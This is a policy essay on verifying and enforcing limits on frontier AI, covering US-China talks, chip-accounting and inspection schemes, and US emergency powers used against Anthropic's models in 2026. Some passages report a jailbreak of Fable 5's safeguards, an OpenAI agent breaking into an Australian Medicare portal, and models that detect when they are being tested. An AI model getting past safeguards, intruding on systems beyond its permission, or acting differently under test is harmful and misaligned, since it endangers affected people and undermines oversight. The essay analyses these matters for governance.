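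Finke therefore recommends a fixed period of restraint, during which a new organization, set up at the start, would work out when development could safely continue. A fixed period without such a body would be simple to verify, but developers who expected it to end could spend the time preparing to speed up again.

Members could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. Finke chose four months because that is about how long the fastest frontier data center took to build, so members could leave in time if an outside country suddenly began to catch up. This reasoning assumes that members couldn't reliably detect such a project in advance. With good monitoring, they could probably accept a longer notice period, which would make the treaty more stable. Under this design, governments can sign with little visibility, though more would improve the agreement. They would need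 more by the end of the fixed period, when someone has to judge whether the danger has passed.

### The United States and China in 2026

According to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), fear of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for Chinese President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in late September. Two days before the talks, Campbell (2026) wrote in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal* that a sweeping agreement to slow AI was unlikely, but that narrower cooperation on the worst risks might be possible.

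The result was narrow. The two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. They didn't fully agree on terminology. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House announced both sides would refer to AI as "super intelligence". But the Chinese statement, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes alongside the American one, uses the name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

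Neither government announced any limit on training, capabilities or release. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, confirmed that there were "no specific new AI developments" (Mills, 2026, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*). Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would tell the other. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements in mid-November still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

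The channel depends on visibility more clearly than any other part of the agreement, because American officials can warn Beijing only about incidents they have heard of. If an unreleased model escapes a company's control, they may have to rely on the company to tell them or on California to pass on a report.

Trump and Xi stated different aims. Trump posted before the meeting that AI should stay "exactly where it is", and The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) described him as arguing for unfettered development to keep the American edge. Xi said the two countries had the ability and the responsibility to keep AI under human control. China was also objecting to American export controls, which it says hold its companies back. A country that is behind has reason to welcome limits on its rival whether or not it fears the technology, so Xi's openness to limits is weak evidence of what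 Chinese officials know.

The White House said the dialogue would meet again by November. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that on November 10, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. It also reported that Trump had been reluctant in September to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) noted that Bessent's plan did not commit either country to slowing down.

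Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Trump told NBC that both leaders wanted "at least minimum guardrails" but hadn't discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, he said he would not allow strong regulation of AI. Three days earlier, his administration had announced tighter restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips.

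The most definite result came from Bessent the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported him saying that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. It is unclear whether officials also held the promised November round of the dialogue. Bessent had said the Shenzhen meeting would advance it, but he did not mention a separate session or any exchange of testing methods when he described the results.

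The military agreement slightly supports the view that governments can accept limits while knowing little about each other's models. It covers how armed forces use AI, so neither country had to reveal or measure anything to make it. But it also required little sacrifice, whereas a limit on capabilities would have directly affected competition. Bessent said that the agreement had "nothing to do with competition", and in the same interview he called for American companies to keep their technological lead as the best defense against dangerous Chinese models.

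### Missing knowledge or missing will

A lack of political will seems to have been a more immediate obstacle to a capability limit than a lack of evidence. Both leaders had heard the warnings, and The Business Times called the September summit the first time they had jointly addressed the possibility that AI could threaten humanity. Trump was reportedly reluctant because he wanted the United States to stay ahead. Knowing more about unreleased models would not remove that reason, and could strengthen it if the models showed a larger American lead.

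The political will to limit AI capabilities depends partly on whether leaders believe the warnings they hear. Trump's position makes sense if he sees AI as a race worth winning and sees no shared danger large enough to outweigh victory. Test results from an unreleased model might change his mind, or they might only convince him that winning is worth more than he had thought. Trump's and Xi's public statements don't settle how either would react.

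Of everything Bessent described, exchanging testing methods could reveal the most, because it might give both governments the same evidence of danger at about the same time. But the American evidence would come only from models that companies had volunteered for testing.

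## Checking that a rival keeps its side

If the United States and China agreed to limit AI, each would want to check that the other was complying. American officials couldn't find out what a Chinese company was doing by examining OpenAI or Anthropic. They would need their own intelligence agencies, or inspectors whom China had agreed to admit. So verification at first seems to give the American government a reason to see into Chinese companies rather than American ones.

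A government that signs an agreement usually has to answer for the companies on its territory. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which owners and users of large data centers would declare which chips they have and what they do with them, and inspectors would check that the declarations were correct and complete. If a company broke the rules, other countries could reasonably expect its government to notice first and report it, and might conclude that the government was complicit if it stayed silent. A government that can't see what its own companies are doing could therefore vouch for a false declaration without knowing it, and be blamed when the violation was discovered.

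### Governments that said they did not know

In the 1980s, Japan's government approved an export it had agreed to block because the exporter misled it. Western countries and Japan had agreed, through a committee called CoCom, not to sell militarily useful technology to the Soviet bloc, including machine tools with three or more independent axes. In 1981 Toshiba Machine sold the Soviet Union four nine-axis machines that could make quieter submarine propellers. It told Japan's trade ministry that they had only two axes, and the ministry approved the export. King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) recounts that a Norwegian company, Kongsberg, got approval for the computer controls by making a similar false claim.

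Japan's export controls depended on companies filing truthful applications, according to the National Academies. Even after a source in Moscow tipped off the ministry, it took the company's denials at face value, The Christian Science Monitor reported. There are two accounts of how the sales were discovered. In one, an employee of a trading company involved in the deal contacted CoCom after trying to blackmail his colleagues. In the other, the US Defense Department noticed that Soviet submarines had become quieter. The Japanese government had paperwork on the sale, but neither account credits it with the discovery. California's summaries of internal AI use also depend on companies reporting truthfully.

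South Korea had a harder task than Japan, which was dealing with allies. It had to convince international inspectors that it hadn't known about its own scientists' experiments. In December 2002 and again in April 2003, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) asked to visit a laser research center at a South Korean nuclear institute. The government refused and maintained that the laser work used no nuclear material. In August 2004, in a fuller declaration under a new protocol, it admitted that scientists there had enriched uranium in 2000. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004) puts the amount at only 200 milligrams, but at enrichment levels of up to 77%. The government said it had discovered the experiments in June 2004 and that only the institute's president had authorized them. Arms Control Today's *IAEA Probes Seoul's Nuclear Program*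 quoted a source who doubted this because the scientists had worked in government facilities.

If South Korea's account is true, its government learned of its own scientists' work around the time it had to prepare a fuller declaration. An agreement can therefore help a government see things it couldn't see when it signed.

The closest parallel to AI is probably the United States' record under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in April 1997. The first US declaration left out commercial chemical plants because Congress had not yet passed a law applying the treaty to private companies. Leklem (1998) reported in *At One Year, CWC Progress Tempered by Limited Transparency* that this undermined American efforts to question India about gaps in its declaration and to use the treaty's inspections against Iran, which the United States suspected of having a stockpile. The industry declarations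 were due in July 1997, but the Commerce Department did not issue the necessary rules until December 30, 1999. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Issues Chemical Industry Regulation*, inspectors who had planned to visit American plants in the meantime went to plants in other countries instead, which those countries resented.

The convention survived all this, and inspectors made more than 200 visits in its first year. So the United States could join an agreement without being able to report on its own industry, but this left it in a weak position to complain about other countries. It lacked the legal power to make companies report. Governments would need the same power under an AI agreement, but they might not need to know what models can do. Companies could declare their chips and training runs directly to inspectors, and the government's main job would be to make them do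 it.

### Declaring sites and counting chips

Baker and colleagues break verification into four questions: whether a company used its declared chips as it claimed, whether that use complied with the rules, whether the same chips were used for anything else, and whether anyone has a large undeclared data center. A cheater will look for the question that inspectors are worst at answering, so the system is only about as reliable as its weakest check.

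Two studies from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute address similar questions. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) concentrates on chips and model tests. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines how governments could tell that nobody was doing banned research. The three works broadly agree on which steps are ready.

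| Step | What it reveals | What is feasible now |
|---|---|---|
| Declare sites and chips, then count them | Inputs | Inspections could start at once, given access to data centers (Scher and Thiergart) |
| Check what the chips are running | Activities | Cheats could probably defeat most tools until there is much more research (Baker and colleagues) |
| Interview staff and inspect records | Activities, and capabilities that staff know about | Interviews are straightforward; automated review of code needs more work (Scher) |
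| Protect and reward whistleblowers | Anything staff know, including hidden sites | Straightforward (Scher) |
| Test models | Capabilities | Basic secure testing is close, but the tests themselves are immature (Scher and Thiergart) |

Declarations about chips are much less sensitive than declarations about how they are used. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were, and the location of a data center is no more dangerous to reveal. But to show how it used its chips, a company would have to declare its training code, data and models, which are its most valuable secrets. Baker and colleagues propose keeping these inside secure computers that run an agreed test and release little more than whether the company passed.

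Inspectors can start with chip factories to check that a declaration is complete. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes making the leading chip producers hand over production and sales records, then comparing the totals with the chips companies have declared. A shortfall would suggest a hidden site. Satellite images and electricity use would provide another check. Scher and Thiergart also prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centers. Only a few companies make the most advanced chips, while a cheat could spread a training run across many smaller sites.

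Checking compliance works well for projects that need thousands of chips and badly for small experiments. Scher cites an estimate that developers could have developed about half of the algorithmic innovations in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with fewer than eight H100 chips. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. But many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret group would eventually want more chips. If it tried to use a monitored data center, inspectors reviewing the training code might notice an undeclared method.

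### Checking what the chips are doing

Once inspectors have found the chips, they can do what Baker and colleagues call compute accounting. The company declares what every chip did, and inspectors verify as much of this as they can. The compute they can't verify must be too little for a violation.

Suppose a data center runs 10,000 chips for 90 days, a total of 21.6 million chip-hours, and inspectors confirm that 95% of those chip-hours went to running existing models for customers. The remaining 5%, about 1.1 million chip-hours, is enough for a training run of about 1.6 × 10^24 operations if each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, a realistic rate for an H100. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban runs above 10^24 operations, so confirming 95% is not enough. Inspectors would have to account for about 97% of the chip-hours at this data center, and a higher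 percentage at a larger one.

A strict limit on training therefore requires very precise accounting. Baker and colleagues design their methods for projects that use thousands of chips for several months. At the same rate, even 2,000 chips running for two months would perform about four times the operations the treaty allows.

Inspectors could check a country's declared computing work by repeating a sample of it on a computer that both countries trust and comparing the results. They could also use power meters to check whether the declared work accounts for the electricity the chips used. Devices on the cables between chips, or security features inside the chips, could record more detail. Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every technical problem they identified, but engineers have not yet built or stress-tested many of these tools. A government that wanted to cheat would have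 ample means to defeat the early versions.

Some cruder methods could be ready sooner. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data center into groups of perhaps 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow connections to everything else. Each group could still answer customers' questions, because text takes up little bandwidth, but the groups couldn't exchange data fast enough to train a large model together efficiently. This would require physical access and monitoring but no access to anyone's code. If no method gives inspectors enough assurance, the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would require owners to switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm that they stay off. Both countries would then lose useful computing, but an agreement would still be possible.

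None of this shows what a model can do. To check a limit on capabilities, inspectors would also have to test models and be sure that the company had given them the right ones. Security features in existing chips can help by letting an outsider test a model without seeing it, and without the company seeing the test. The UK AI Security Institute has tried this in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined. Scher and Thiergart warn that current chips may not withstand a determined government. Even if engineers fixed that, inspectors might be unable to verify many important properties of a model, because the science of testing is at an early stage.

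Capability tests could also help enforce limits on compute or research. If those limits are working, a country's models should stop improving, so Scher proposes outside tests to look for unexplained gains. The tests would be most useful where inspectors can see little of the development. A gain would be grounds for an investigation but not proof of cheating, because nobody can reliably predict capabilities from inputs, and some models can detect when they are being tested. The tests would work much better with access to unreleased models, since a country that was cheating would have little reason to release models that revealed it.

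### People and records

The methods most ready for use depend on people. Scher lists 28 methods and expects whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to work best against secret projects. He suggests copying the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. Offering asylum to a whistleblower's family might help when the government runs the project. Even so, reporting a state project to foreigners would probably be much riskier in China than in the United States.

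Inspectors could also interview researchers, as the Chemical Weapons Convention already allows at chemical plants. Companies could be required to keep records of experiments, code changes and meetings, and produce them on request. Or several employees from different divisions could periodically sign a statement that nobody is doing banned research. Scher thinks such statements would cost little but wouldn't work against a highly competent cheat. Records are better evidence, because research is difficult and people tend to write things down.

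But software can disappear more completely than a nuclear experiment. In 1997, IAEA inspectors took samples at a South Korean reactor site and found traces of plutonium from a 1982 experiment. A deleted model leaves no such residue, so inspectors would have to rely more on people's memories and on copies that somebody forgot to delete.

Verification methods that rely on people work best when a violation needs many participants. Today, a large secret project would have to recruit from the small group of people who can do frontier research, and governments could monitor them. As AI takes over more of the research, a secret project could need chips and a capable model but hardly any people who might talk. These methods may therefore become less reliable just as limits become more urgent, and the technical tools that could replace them aren't finished. This is a strong argument for starting work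 on verification tools early, but not for access to unreleased American models.

### Whole-lab inspection

AI Frontiers published its commentary on August 5, 2026, a week after "Pacing the Frontier", and argued that governments don't need to wait for the unfinished technology. It proposed whole-lab inspection, in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies. Inspectors would have roughly the same access as a company's head of security, but could not change anything. They could enter offices and data centers and read internal messages, work logs, code and records of how the company uses its chips.

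Much of the equipment already exists. According to AI Frontiers, companies log their experiments to track computing costs, and most record employees' screens and keystrokes to produce training data. Inspectors could use AI agents to search these records for possible violations, then question the staff involved. They could enforce rules that can't be checked by counting chips, such as a limit on how long AI agents may work without supervision, or a ban on training that substantially improves a model's general abilities. AI Frontiers argues that only political will is missing, and that such inspections could support a slowdown lasting many years while the two countries develop better methods.

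Scher and Thiergart partly agree, since they write that physical access can often substitute for technology. Much of the difficulty that they and Baker et al. describe comes from trying to verify compliance without revealing secrets. A country willing to reveal its secrets would find it easier to show that it was complying.

Whole-lab inspection is less useful for finding undeclared sites. For those, AI Frontiers relies on chip records, satellites and electricity data, and says that large projects would be difficult to hide. This is probably true of projects with many thousands of chips. But Scher considers secret data centers the hardest problem in verification, and a company could pass every inspection at its headquarters while its government ran a smaller project elsewhere.

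Under the proposal, Chinese inspectors would see far more of OpenAI and Anthropic than American officials have any legal right to see today. Governments wouldn't need this knowledge before reaching an agreement, because the agreement would provide it. They would still need a way to compel private companies to let the inspectors in, and the chemical weapons case suggests that the United States could take years to pass the necessary laws. AI Frontiers expects a political shock to speed up the legislation.

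The most obvious objection to inspection is that inspectors would learn trade secrets and pass them on. AI Frontiers argues that governments can steal these secrets anyway. Researchers move between companies and share breakthroughs on internal message boards, spies can bribe or coerce employees, and hackers can get in through software or the hardware supply chain. If so, inspection would give a rival little it couldn't already get.

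### When inspection reveals too much

Rival countries often spend heavily on weapons when both would be better off agreeing not to. The usual explanation is fear of cheating, but a country could remove its rival's fear by letting inspectors go anywhere. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that countries refuse this access because the inspectors would also learn how to defeat them.

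Their model has one country that might secretly build a weapon and another that watches it. Leaving out a small discount for the future, the first country will keep its promise if

(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × *S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*

Here λ is the chance that a secret project succeeds within a given period, and τ is the chance that the other country detects it. *S* is the most the cheat can lose if the deal ends, *G* is its gain if the project succeeds, and *k* is the cost of trying. The left side is the expected loss from cheating. The deal ends if the project succeeds, because the model assumes everyone then finds out, or if the other country detects the project before it succeeds. The right side is the expected gain.

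If *S* is 4, *G* is 10, *k* is 0.5 and λ is 20%, the chance of detection must be at least 22%. If better AI tools raised the chance of quick success to 30% and nothing else changed, the chance of detection would have to be at least 46%. So the faster a country could build a forbidden system in secret, the more closely its rival must watch. AI may need even closer monitoring than the formula suggests, because a country that succeeded might keep its new model secret and use it to build the next one.

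The formula gives a minimum level of openness. There is also a maximum, beyond which inspectors would learn so much that their government would rather exploit the information than keep the deal. An agreement is possible only if the minimum is no higher than the maximum.

Coe and Vaynman use this to explain Iraq's behavior before the 2003 war. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programs by 1996, but it still obstructed inspectors. The office that had hidden the programs also protected Saddam Hussein, so inspecting it would have helped the United States try to overthrow him. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq still had weapons. Between the world wars, by contrast, the great powers were able to limit battleships because spies could easily see them being built. Limits on armies and aircraft would have required inspections, which Britain resisted partly because they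 would have revealed how weak its defenses were.

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, studied 24 military technologies and found that countries rarely reached arms control agreements when a weapon was hard to distinguish from civilian technology and was also closely tied to the rest of a country's economy and armed forces. They place AI in this "dead zone" and recommend that countries try to regulate behavior instead of capabilities.

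Their argument mainly concerns limits on military AI, for which an inspector would have to tell military systems from civilian ones. A limit on all large training runs avoids that problem because it treats both alike. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar option from the 1930s, when the great powers could have banned all motor vehicles. That would have been easier to verify than a ban on military vehicles alone, but it would have deprived their economies of cars and trucks. A ban on frontier training would be less drastic, since people could keep using existing models, but it would still sacrifice civilian benefits to make cheating easier to detect.

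### Which view fits AI

AI Frontiers disagrees with Coe and Vaynman less than it seems to. In Coe and Vaynman's model, two countries can always make a deal if inspection reveals nothing that would help a rival in a conflict. AI Frontiers claims that rivals can steal the secrets anyway, which implies that AI meets this condition. If that claim is wrong, the trade-off may itself explain the lack of political will, because leaders would be refusing inspections that would endanger their country.

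The evidence on theft is mixed. The AI Futures Project says Chinese companies already learn a great deal from American ones but remain months behind. If American secrets leaked immediately, the remaining lead would have to come mainly from having more and better chips. Nobody outside the companies and the intelligence agencies can say how much of the lead comes from chips. Stealing some secrets is also different from having permanent access to all of them. AI Frontiers is probably right that companies leak, but it hasn't shown that inspection would add little.

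Inspections could expose more than trade secrets. According to AI Frontiers, if a country refused inspection, its rival could still slow it down by sabotaging chip suppliers or corrupting training runs. Inspectors who had spent a year inside a company's data centers would know how to do this. A developer's files might also describe military work or unfixed software flaws that its models have found.

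Inspection would be safer under a strict limit than a loose one. If neither country could carry out large training runs, a stolen training method would be of little use until the agreement broke down. Under a mild slowdown, Chinese companies could immediately use what they learned from American ones, so the United States would give up part of its lead. A greater shared danger would also help, because it raises *S*, which lets an agreement survive with less monitoring, and makes quitting the agreement to race less attractive.

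China would probably object for different reasons than the United States. Coe and Vaynman found that the United States favored inspections in the Cold War partly because American society was already open and the Soviet Union had more to hide. China is behind in AI and has fewer technical secrets to lose, but foreign inspectors reading a Chinese company's internal messages could learn a lot about the company's dealings with the state.

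Countries can also try to limit what inspectors learn. A neutral body could report only whether each side was complying, if both sides trusted it and neither had placed spies in it. American and Soviet negotiators agreed on missile inspections in 1987 partly because they had found ways to show inspectors less. The secure computers that Baker and colleagues propose would similarly let a country prove that it had followed the rules on AI without handing over its models. AI Frontiers is right that inspections could begin without these computers, but if theft is harder than it assumes, the United States and China may refuse inspections until the computers exist.

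## Using emergency powers over AI developers

The US government doesn't need a treaty or foreign inspectors to restrain companies on its own territory. If officials learned that a developer had built something dangerous, they could use emergency powers, existing laws that let them order a company to act or stop at short notice. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a 2024 memo from the Institute for Law & AI, surveyed these laws and concluded that they couldn't support a complete licensing system for frontier AI. But officials can use them to issue individual orders. The Commerce Department did so in June 2026, and two frontier models were offline within five hours.

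### What the laws allow

| Power | What officials must find | What they can order | Does it reach training and internal use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act, Title I | The order promotes the national defense | Companies put government contracts first; the president allocates materials, services and facilities | Possibly, but no president has tried |
| Defense Production Act, Title VII | The government needs the information to administer the act | Companies hand over information | Yes, but only to require reports |
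| International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) | A national emergency that comes largely from abroad | Bans or conditions on dealings with foreign countries or nationals | Mostly not |
| Export controls | For example, an unacceptable risk that foreign military intelligence will get the item | A license before the item goes abroad or to a foreign national | Only through foreign staff |

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 to steer industry toward military needs during the Korean War. It has since widened the definition of "national defense" several times, and official guidance now covers cyberattacks and pandemics. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* that agencies regularly use Title I to move their own orders to the front of a supplier's queue. Title I also lets the government allocate goods and services, but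 it has rarely used that power since rationing copper and aluminum in the 1950s.

Of the powers in the three main laws, only this allocation power might stop a training run. The Institute for Law & AI's memo describes how the government could give scarce chips only to companies that meet safety conditions, or order companies that don't meet them to put different work first. Officials could also try ordering developers to use all their chips for customers' work, which would closely resemble the stopgap pause that the AI Futures Project proposed. But the memo calls this kind of use unprecedentedly aggressive, and courts might not allow it. Rozenshtein notes that judges are skeptical when the executive branch claims vast authority from ambiguous wording, and that the Supreme Court recently struck down the core of the Trump administration's emergency tariffs on those grounds.

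Those tariffs rested on IEEPA, the law that presidents use most often in emergencies. It lets them investigate, regulate or prohibit transactions that involve a foreign country or national. A president could use it to make American developers pass a safety evaluation before selling subscriptions abroad, which would be a serious threat to companies with customers worldwide. But a company that trains a model on its own chips in Texas, for its own American researchers, isn't obviously dealing with anyone foreign. The law also exempts "informational materials", and it is unclear whether these include a model's weights (the numbers that training produces).

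Export controls are the quickest of these powers to use. The Commerce Department normally publishes lists of items that need a license, but it can also send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a license requirement immediately and without public consultation. In August 2022 it used one to stop Nvidia from selling certain chips to China and Russia. The rules also treat showing a controlled item to a foreign national inside the United States as an export, so a letter can restrict what a company shows foreign nationals in its offices.

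Section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934 comes closer to a power to shut down AI. During a national emergency, it lets the president close or take over certain devices that emit radio waves, which on a generous reading include data centers. The devices must also be suitable as navigational aids beyond five miles. No president has used the clause, and according to the memo, one is unlikely to use it for AI.

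### The 2023 reporting rule

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act only to collect information. It directed the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing, or intending to develop, models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, the threshold that California later adopted. Companies had to report their training runs, how they secured them, who held the model's weights, and the results of tests in which experts tried to make the model misbehave. Bloomberg Law's *Biden’s AI Order Taps Cold War Crisis Powers for Tech Oversight* (2023) listed OpenAI, Microsoft and Google among the companies likely to report. The order also used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act to start work on a rule that would require cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models.

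The 2023 order's reporting duty gave the federal government information that it lacks today. Training triggered the duty, so it covered models that a company never meant to release, and it applied before training began. The order gave officials no power to stop a training run they had read about, though they could have used what they learned to act under another law.

The Commerce Department had begun demanding reports by late January 2024. Critics said that the act was about production, not restriction. According to the memo, this argument was weak, although open-ended reporting in peacetime was indeed unusual. The department had mostly used this power for one-off surveys of particular industries, and its last survey of the AI industry was in 1994. In September 2024 it proposed a regulation to make the reports quarterly, but it had not finalized the regulation when President Trump revoked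 the whole order on January 20, 2025.

A president could therefore require AI developers to disclose unreleased capabilities to the government without a new law from Congress, but the next president could end that requirement in a day. The revocation did not change the statute, so a later administration could issue a similar order as long as Congress keeps renewing the act.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

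On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released one new model in two forms. The public version, Fable 5, had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of organizations that were using it to find and fix software flaws.

Officials already knew a good deal about both. A source quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) said Anthropic had told them about the planned release several times and they had not objected. In Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a person close to the company said the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved it. But officials did not all agree. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls even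 before the launch.

The new information came from Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. Its researchers had found a "jailbreak", a way of prompting Fable 5 that got around its safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on June 11, during a call about something else. They referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and the two spoke the same day. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning, Axios reported.

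An Anthropic source told Axios that the government phoned at 1 p.m. on June 12 and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. The company argued that the jailbreak was minor. At 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a license before any foreign national anywhere, including Anthropic's own employees, could use either model. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the danger and that officials had presented their evidence only verbally. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had cut off access for everyone.

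The letter relied on two legal grounds, which the law firm Mayer Brown sets out in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One was a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was the rule on "is informed" letters, which requires an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China or Russia. Both were a stretch, because customers use these models over the internet and never receive a copy, and Commerce had said in three published opinions between 2009 and 2014 that remote access to software is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department the power to control remote access. Such letters usually concern particular foreign buyers, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*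 (2026) called the breadth of this one unprecedented.

An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada soon sued. But breaking the order could have brought criminal penalties, and companies facing that risk usually comply before they challenge an order. A government can therefore use a power with a weak legal basis to take a model offline long before a judge considers whether the order is lawful.

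Restoring access took longer. Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington and trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The classifier blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. On June 26 Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign employees and a list of approved organizations from the license requirement for Mythos 5. He reserved the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The remaining controls ended on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

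### Why GPT-5.6 came out in stages

Things went more smoothly for OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6, and officials used no emergency powers. OpenAI had been showing the model to the government for about a month when, in late June, two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology policy, asked it to release the model first to a small group of partners. A source told Axios that they did so because the model had "Mythos-like" capability (*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026).

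OpenAI agreed, and on June 26 it opened a preview to about 20 companies that the government had approved. Axios reported in *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) that OpenAI had expected to stagger the release but hadn't expected officials to approve each customer. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) called the arrangement a short-term step that shouldn't become the default. CAISI ran further tests while OpenAI's engineers stayed in Washington to answer questions, and the full release followed on July 9.

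Axios' *Scoop* (2026) called this a green light from the administration. A White House official objected that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies decide for themselves when to release. This was legally correct, because Trump's June executive order rules out compulsory licensing. But OpenAI had just seen its main rival lose two models in an evening. A person familiar with the Anthropic order told Axios that it amounted to a licensing regime in practice, because no company would now defy the White House.

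The two cases give some support to the practical reading of the argument, that governments can act without visibility but act better with it. Officials knew about GPT-5.6 early enough to ask for a delay before anyone depended on the model, whereas with Fable 5 they withdrew a product that Anthropic said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. The comparison is imperfect because officials had also known about Fable 5 in advance, and the administration had been feuding with Anthropic for months over military uses of its models.

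Officials had known since April that Mythos-class models were exceptionally good at hacking, which is the kind of knowledge that supporters of visibility usually emphasize. On June 11, they learned from Amazon's report that the safeguards might not hold. Outsiders found the weakness within days of release, after months of contact between Anthropic and the government had not revealed it.

### Release stopped, but development continued

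Semafor's technology editor, Albergotti (2026), noted in *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* that safety experts had long called for a pause in developing the most powerful models. With the Commerce Department's order, Albergotti wrote, "that pause may finally have happened."

Neither the order nor the request to OpenAI restricted training, and there is no sign that the release delays slowed frontier AI development. The public lost access to Fable 5 for 19 days and waited 13 days between the GPT-5.6 preview and the full release. Meanwhile, both companies could keep building successors, and by August 7 OpenAI was already worried about the hacking ability of Astra, its next model.

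The order may have accidentally slowed Anthropic's own research. Many of its staff are foreign nationals, and for two weeks the law barred them from the company's best models. American staff could keep using those models, and everyone still had the older ones, so the effect was probably small. But it shows how an export control might affect internal development. If Commerce sent a similar letter about an unreleased model, foreign researchers would have to stop working on it until they had a license, and a company that depended on them might have to stop too.

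Officials would have to know that the model existed to send that letter. They could name Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because Anthropic had announced both. This is the strongest case for visibility among emergency powers, because the tools that work fastest target particular items and companies. Officials could allocate chips without knowing what models can do, but that is the order courts would be most likely to reject.

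Using emergency powers only when a model is released could make it harder for governments to see unreleased capabilities. A developer that expects officials to intervene at release, but not during internal use, has a reason to keep the model internal for longer, when officials see the least of it.

### A breach that stayed hidden for three months

In the same month as the Anthropic order, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian portal for data from Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, published by Information Age in November 2026, reported that the Australian government wasn't told until September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

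Whatever their legal powers, Australian officials could do nothing about the breach in June because they didn't know about it. They couldn't ask OpenAI to shut down the agent, check other government systems for intrusions or warn other countries. The delay seems to have done little damage, but only because the breach was minor, which nobody in the Australian government could judge at the time. US officials had reacted to a jailbreak within a day because Amazon's chief executive mentioned it on the phone. No outsider with access to senior officials appears to have noticed the Australian breach.

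Australia lacked prompt notice of an incident, which testing models before release would not have provided. California's reporting law gives foreign governments no right to be told about attacks on their own systems.

### Acting on thin knowledge

The Anthropic order is good evidence that a government can act without knowing what unreleased models can do. Officials acted within a day, based on a report about one jailbreak, and without publishing any evidence. Emergency powers exist for this kind of situation. If Amazon had found a way to unlock all of the model's hacking skills, taking a week to test carefully could have been disastrous.

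But the evidence seems to have been weaker than officials thought. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the jailbreak led the model to find several software flaws and write code exploiting one of them. When the company gave the same tasks to other models, weaker ones, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the exploit. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but outside experts who looked at the research agreed. Katie Moussouris of Luta Security told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders ask. O'Brien reported that Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, said almost nobody in his industry saw a factual basis for the order.

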